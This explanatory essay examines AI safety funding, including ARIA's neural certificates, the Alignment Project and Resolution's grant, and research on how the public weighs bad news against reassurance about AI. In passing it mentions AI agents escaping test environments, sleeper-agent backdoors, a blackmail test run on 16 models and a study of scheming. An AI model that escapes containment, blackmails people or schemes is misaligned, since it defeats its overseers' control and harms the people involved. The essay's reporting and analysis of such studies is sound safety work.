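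Certificates for image classifiers are proofs about a neural network, but they cover only small changes to a picture. ARIA is funding work on networks that control physical equipment, where people can often define danger by measurable quantities such as speed or voltage. Ammann warns that it may not be feasible to prove directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable.

The thesis proposes *neural certificates* as an alternative. A traditional example is the Lyapunov function, which gives every state $x$ of a system a number $V(x)$ that is zero at the desired state and positive everywhere else. If

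$$V(x_{t+1}) < V(x_t)$$

at every step until the system reaches that state, then under some technical conditions it must settle there. Suppose a controller halves the deviation from the correct voltage at each step, and let $V$ be the square of the deviation. $V$ then falls to a quarter of its previous value each time, which proves that the deviation shrinks towards zero without anyone having to trace every possible path.

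Writing $V$ by hand may be hopeless for a complicated system, but a second neural network can learn a candidate. A checker then has to confirm that the candidate works for every state it is supposed to cover. The result would be a guarantee about an AI controller, though again only relative to a model of the equipment.

A language model that talks to people and uses the internet has no comparable list of states or agreed measure of danger. ARIA's project on containing AI agents avoids this difficulty if it can prove properties of the container. A proof that an agent can't escape its test environment through a software flaw would be valuable after the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, although it wouldn't show that the agent has good intentions or gives safe advice.

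### What other funders ask for

The Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK AI Security Institute, has a broader aim than ARIA. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the fund's subjects include computational complexity theory, economic theory and game theory. In the first round, the institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000 each. The money came from governments, charities and companies, including about £5.6 million from OpenAI.

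In July 2026 Coefficient Giving, the charitable funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, promised a much larger grant of up to $160 million to Resolution, a new non-profit that wants to automate alignment research. Coefficient Giving's chief executive called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Of the total, $52 million depends on Resolution's hiring and its need for computing, according to its *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Resolution plans to make alignment more reliable or find evidence of why that is hard.

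The table classifies the money by whether its main purpose is to find failures, prevent them or prove their absence.

| Funding | Amount | Main purpose | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA, first theory call | Up to £3.5 million in the first year | Proving absence | High |
| ARIA, cybersecurity builders | £2.5–3.5 million per team | Proving absence, mostly in ordinary software | High |
| ARIA, cybersecurity red team | £2–3 million | Finding failures | High |
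| Alignment Project, first round | About £27 million | Mixed, probably mostly prevention | Low |
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution | $108 million, plus $52 million with conditions | Mixed, probably mostly prevention | Low |

The last two labels are uncertain because they rely on broad descriptions rather than a count of individual projects. Theory is especially hard to classify. A proof that a method of supervising AI works only under certain conditions is both a guarantee within those conditions and a guide to finding failures outside them.

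Resolution's grant is bigger than the two British programmes combined, so how it is classified determines which purpose appears to receive the most money. Resolution wrote in its launch announcement that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", which is a reason to class the grant closer to proof. But it meant that theory helps researchers choose promising directions, and it didn't promise a proof that any particular AI is safe. The grant also can't represent all of Coefficient Giving's funding, since a funder may spread money for finding failures across many smaller awards.

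Resolution's founders include Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, and other members of the team that ran the Alignment Project. They helped shape what the public fund supported and then persuaded a charity to back their own plans, so the two funding decisions aren't independent signs of enthusiasm for theory.

### Did a failure persuade the funders?

None of these funders says that a particular failure demonstration persuaded it to pay. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* comes closest, citing "signs from small-scale experiments" that advanced AI could undermine its intended objectives. That could describe the sleeper agents or the blackmail test, but the passage doesn't name an experiment. OpenAI says it supports outside research because today's leading methods might not work on more capable systems.

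ARIA's cybersecurity call is more specific and opens with flaws that Anthropic's models had found in widely used software. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity. Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. ARIA uses these counterexamples to the software's security to argue for funding guarantees. The flaws can't explain the original £59 million, because the programme was already about two years old by then.

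Dalrymple's position at ARIA probably explains more. ARIA had published the programme's first thesis in early 2024, before the joint paper appeared, and Dalrymple was already working there. ARIA looks for projects that are unlikely to succeed without its help, and it lets directors change course before they have a complete plan. Such a funder can support an idea because nobody has made it work yet. A typical grant committee wants preliminary results and would have had much less reason to fund it.

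## How people weigh bad news against reassurance

A funder such as ARIA can consult experts for months before deciding what to believe about a safety method. Most people who hear about a chatbot's failure, or about a fix, do so through a short article and have little reason to look further. Psychologists were studying how people respond to similar news about nuclear plants, food additives and medicines decades before chatbots existed. They have generally found that bad news has more effect than good news. They disagree about why, and some of the proposed explanations would make it quite sensible to react more strongly to bad news.

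### Trust in a nuclear plant

For *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), the best-known study, Slovic asked 103 college students how 45 imaginary news events would affect their trust in the managers of a nearby nuclear plant. The good news included a year without reported safety problems, and the bad news included officials covering up a possible problem. The bad events affected trust much more. Slovic called this the *asymmetry principle*, meaning that trust is easier to destroy than to create. He saw conflicts over risk as a side effect of democratic participation, made worse by technological and social changes that destroy trust, rather than as the result of public ignorance or irrationality.

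The students may have been reasoning well, because a quiet year is weak evidence of good management. Suppose a well-run plant has a 98% chance of getting through a year without a reported problem, and a badly run plant has an 80% chance. Someone who starts out 50% confident that a plant is well run should be about 55% confident after a quiet year and about 9% confident after a year with a reported problem. An unbiased person would therefore shift by about 41 points after bad news but only 5 after good news.

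White and Eiser (2005), in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, found support for this kind of explanation. They reanalysed Slovic's data and found less asymmetry for general policies than for concrete events. In a new study, they compared nuclear power with the drug industry, which they treated as less risky. The asymmetry was weaker for the drug industry, where good policies affected trust more than bad ones did.

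This matters for AI because developers often describe safety as a policy, such as testing every model before release, while the public hears about failures as events. Some of the apparent preference for bad news could therefore be a preference for events. If so, people might give good news more weight when it describes an event. For example, the helicopter software that withstood sustained attacks in DARPA's programme is easier to picture than a promise to verify software.

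### Believing a study that finds danger

Slovic's students judged managers, but Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2001), in *Better Negative than Positive*, studied how much people trust scientific results, which is closer to the problem of null results in AI safety. In the first of their three studies, people trusted research that indicated a health risk more than research that indicated little risk, however credible the source was. In the second, confidence in the research rose with the size of the danger it indicated. In the third, people had more confidence in animal tests suggesting that a food additive was harmful to humans than in tests suggesting it was harmless.

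Some of this caution is justified, because an animal test that finds no harm may have been too small to detect it. A large effect is also less likely to be a fluke than a small one. But if a study was badly designed, a frightening result from it deserves no more trust than a comforting one.

White, Pahl and colleagues noticed in *Trust in Risky Messages* (2003) that the bad news in earlier research was usually a definite finding and the good news was usually a null result, so people might simply have preferred definite findings. They separated the type of news from the type of finding in an experiment with 235 people, who still trusted messages that a food additive was risky more than reassuring ones. However, only people who already disliked additives distrusted the reassuring messages.

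White and colleagues then showed 252 participants messages about a vitamin, which people viewed favourably. Participants had more confidence in messages that fitted their existing attitude, and good news changed their view of the risk more than bad news did. The researchers concluded that the supposed negativity bias might really be a *confirmatory bias*, a tendency to trust information that agrees with what one already thinks.

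People's tendency to favour news that confirms their beliefs doesn't seem to fully explain why bad news carries more weight. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Those with clear opinions interpreted events to fit them, but people in the middle still gave bad news more weight. *New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) reports two surveys in which both the type of news and people's earlier trust in an industry affected their trust afterwards. Even after hearing good news, people who had distrusted the industry trusted it less than others did.

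If people judge evidence mainly by whether it confirms their views, an AI enthusiast should find the null results on biological weapons more believable than the MIT classroom exercise, and a worried person should do the opposite. In June 2026, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 9% were more excited than concerned. More Americans would therefore believe a report of a failure than a reassuring result, even if nobody had a general preference for bad news.

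Telling people about risks can also help build trust. Conchie and Burns (2008), in *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations*, ran an experimental survey of 393 student nurses and found that open communication about risks at work was important in developing trust in how managers handled them. Their results were consistent with the asymmetry principle, which holds that trust is easier to lose than to gain. A company that publishes its own model's failures may gain some trust for its openness and lose some for the failures. We can't tell from the nurses' answers which effect would be larger for an AI company.

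Siegrist (2021), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, points out that most studies of trust are surveys, which provide limited information about causes. The events in Slovic's study were also imaginary, and people who read a list of events and expect to lose trust might not lose it when they read about a real one in a newspaper.

### What newspapers print and readers click

In March 1991, the medical journal JAMA published two studies of radiation and cancer back to back in the same issue, one that found a risk and one that did not. Koren searched databases covering 168 North American daily newspapers for the following week and found 19 reports in 17 newspapers. Nine covered only the study that found a risk, ten covered both, and none covered only the null result. The articles that covered both averaged 354 words on the study that found a risk and 192 on the other.

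The same journal published both studies on the same day, so neither timing nor the journal's prestige can explain the difference. Differences between the studies, such as their size or the people exposed, could still explain it, and a single pair can't rule that out. More than half of the reports did mention the null result, which suggests that null results spread further when paired with a finding of danger.

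Editors seem to do much of the selecting between good and bad news. In research on medical news described by the University of Bristol, journals were equally likely to issue press releases about good and bad news, but newspapers were more likely to print the bad. Similarly, most headlines about OpenAI's anti-scheming study left out the fix.

Readers give editors some reason to favor bad news. In *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues used records from Upworthy, a website that tested headlines by randomly showing visitors different ones for the same story. Their main analysis covered 12,448 of these experiments, with about 2.8 million clicks. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

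These are relative changes. The average headline got clicks from 1.39% of the people who saw it, so one more negative word would raise that to about 1.42%, or three extra clicks for every 10,000 views. Even an advantage this small could produce headlines as one-sided as those about the anti-scheming study if every editor picks the version that seems likely to do slightly better.

Robertson and colleagues had predicted that words associated with fear would attract clicks, but headlines with more of these words got slightly fewer clicks. Sad words attracted clicks, and angry words had no clear effect. Many warnings about AI rely on fear, so the general result for negative words may not apply to them. Robertson and colleagues suggest that fear and anger may matter more when people decide what to share, because sharing, unlike clicking, is public.

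Upworthy also specialised in clickbait, and the experiments compared different headlines for the same story. They can show that a headline with "wrong" in it gets more clicks than one with "wonderful", but not whether an article about a jailbreak would get more clicks than one about a better filter.

Other research on sharing finds an advantage for positive news. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* (Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which readers were more likely to share *New York Times* articles that expressed positive or strongly arousing emotions. It also cites evidence from social media that positive posts may become more popular while negative posts spread faster. The apparent preference for bad news therefore depends on whether researchers measure clicks, shares or speed.

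### Seeing an algorithm err

People may judge machines more harshly than each other. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants in total. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information.

The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group saw how well the model predicted results for 15 students, another saw how well their own predictions did, a third saw both, and the last saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's on the next ten students, at a dollar for each prediction that was close enough. Participants who had seen how the model did were less likely to choose it, even if they had just seen it outperform them.

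This is stronger evidence of a mistake than Slovic's study because there was a right answer. The model was more accurate in all five studies, so people who rejected it could expect to earn less. They had also seen a fair sample of its performance, not a single hand-picked failure. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute the result to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same error. A single crash could similarly put people off driverless cars, even if the cars crash less often than human drivers.

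A follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

Later research also casts doubt on the idea that people generally dislike AI. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from experiments with 76,142 people over two decades. On average, people responded 0.21 standard deviations less favourably to AI than to the alternative. If responses follow a bell curve, a random response to the alternative would be more favourable than a random response to AI about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The gap was smaller in more realistic studies and had almost disappeared in the most recent years, especially for judgements of competence. It was larger for robots and in areas such as transport and public safety.

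People prefer AI to human experts for some tasks, and MIT Sloan (2025) gives the example of stock forecasts. *AI aversion or appreciation* (2025), the review behind that example, explains the mixed results by how people judge the task. They tend to prefer AI when it seems more capable than a person and the task doesn't seem to need personal treatment.

Neither review refutes the 2015 result, because both mostly concern how people respond to AI in general, while Dietvorst and colleagues studied how people respond after seeing it make mistakes. Someone could like ChatGPT more than any earlier software and still quickly lose confidence in it after a bad answer.

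### Good news about AI spreads too

Some of AI's successes have become famous, which suggests that people don't simply prefer bad news. DeepMind's AlphaGo became famous in 2016 by beating Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. In 2024, two DeepMind researchers shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. ChatGPT became a household name months before the 2023 jailbreak paper because people were impressed by what it could do.

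One case is enough to show a success, such as winning a match, just as it is enough to show a failure. Reporters can describe a match move by move, but when a failure doesn't happen, they have no event to describe. How far a result spreads may therefore depend less on whether the news is good or bad than on whether it is a single event that someone can retell.

Some capability news is also good and bad at once. When Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a reader could admire the achievement or worry about what criminals might do with the same ability. People sorting stories into positive and negative could reasonably disagree about where to put this one.

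Americans have also used AI more while worrying about it. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share who used it daily in their personal lives rose from 14% in April 2025 to 21% in November, and the share who never used it fell from 51% to 38%. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll published in March, also found growing use and worsening opinion. People who hear about failures evidently don't always stop using the product, perhaps because they have seen it work.

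Heavy users think better of AI than other people do. In a survey from February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found negative views among 34% of heavy users and 46% of people who didn't use AI. Experience may have reassured the heavy users, or people who already liked AI may have been more willing to use it. Even among heavy users, only 23% had positive views, fewer than had negative ones.

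### What the polls can't separate

Recent polls show high public concern about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 American adults, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. About eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority. In a YouGov (2026) poll from early May, 71% said the pace was too fast.

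People can worry about AI for many reasons without having heard of failure demonstrations such as sleeper agents, so the demonstrations may not explain these numbers. About as many people in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, said his main concern was losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks. A majority in a May survey by CBS News (2026) expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and most people in a Pew Research Center (2026) survey expected it to put their personal information at risk.

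Changes in survey answers over time don't show that the demonstrations made people more worried either. Between Pew Research Center's surveys in June 2025 and June 2026, newspapers covered the 16-model blackmail study and OpenAI's study of scheming. The share of adults more concerned than excited rose from 50% to 52%, which could be chance. The stories could still have raised concern while something else, such as people's growing experience with useful chatbots, lowered it. The question also asked about AI in daily life, so someone could become much more worried about a rogue AI without changing their answer.

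Politics may have moved opinion too. In YouGov's poll at the end of May, 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In the September AP-NORC poll, 54% of Republicans said so, compared with 76% of Democrats. President Trump's opposition to slowing AI down may have influenced some of his supporters, but the drop among Republicans could also come from differences in the polls' samples and wording.

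To find out whether reading about the blackmail test makes people more concerned, researchers have to decide at random who reads about it. A pollster could compare the concern of people who had heard about the test with that of people who hadn't, but a difference wouldn't show that the story caused it, because worried people may pay more attention to such stories.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the effect of AI warnings in three online experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines increased concern about catastrophe, at least during the experiments, but people remained more worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation.

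That design doesn't compare a failure with an assurance result on the same question. A closer test would show Anthropic's blackmail result to one group, the later zero scores to another, both to a third and neither to a fourth. It would then measure each group's concern, trust in developers and support for regulation. If the group that saw both ended up as worried as the group that saw only the blackmail result, the later scores would have failed to reassure even the people who saw them. Asking everyone again a month later would show which result they remembered.

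Organised campaigns make it even harder to trace public opinion to particular findings. The Center for AI Policy's exhibition for Congress and Anthropic's blackmail test were both meant partly to persuade policymakers. Industry money also funds political groups on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour lighter regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports stronger safeguards. A voter who has seen advertisements from both groups may tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast without having heard of the blackmail test or the zero scores.
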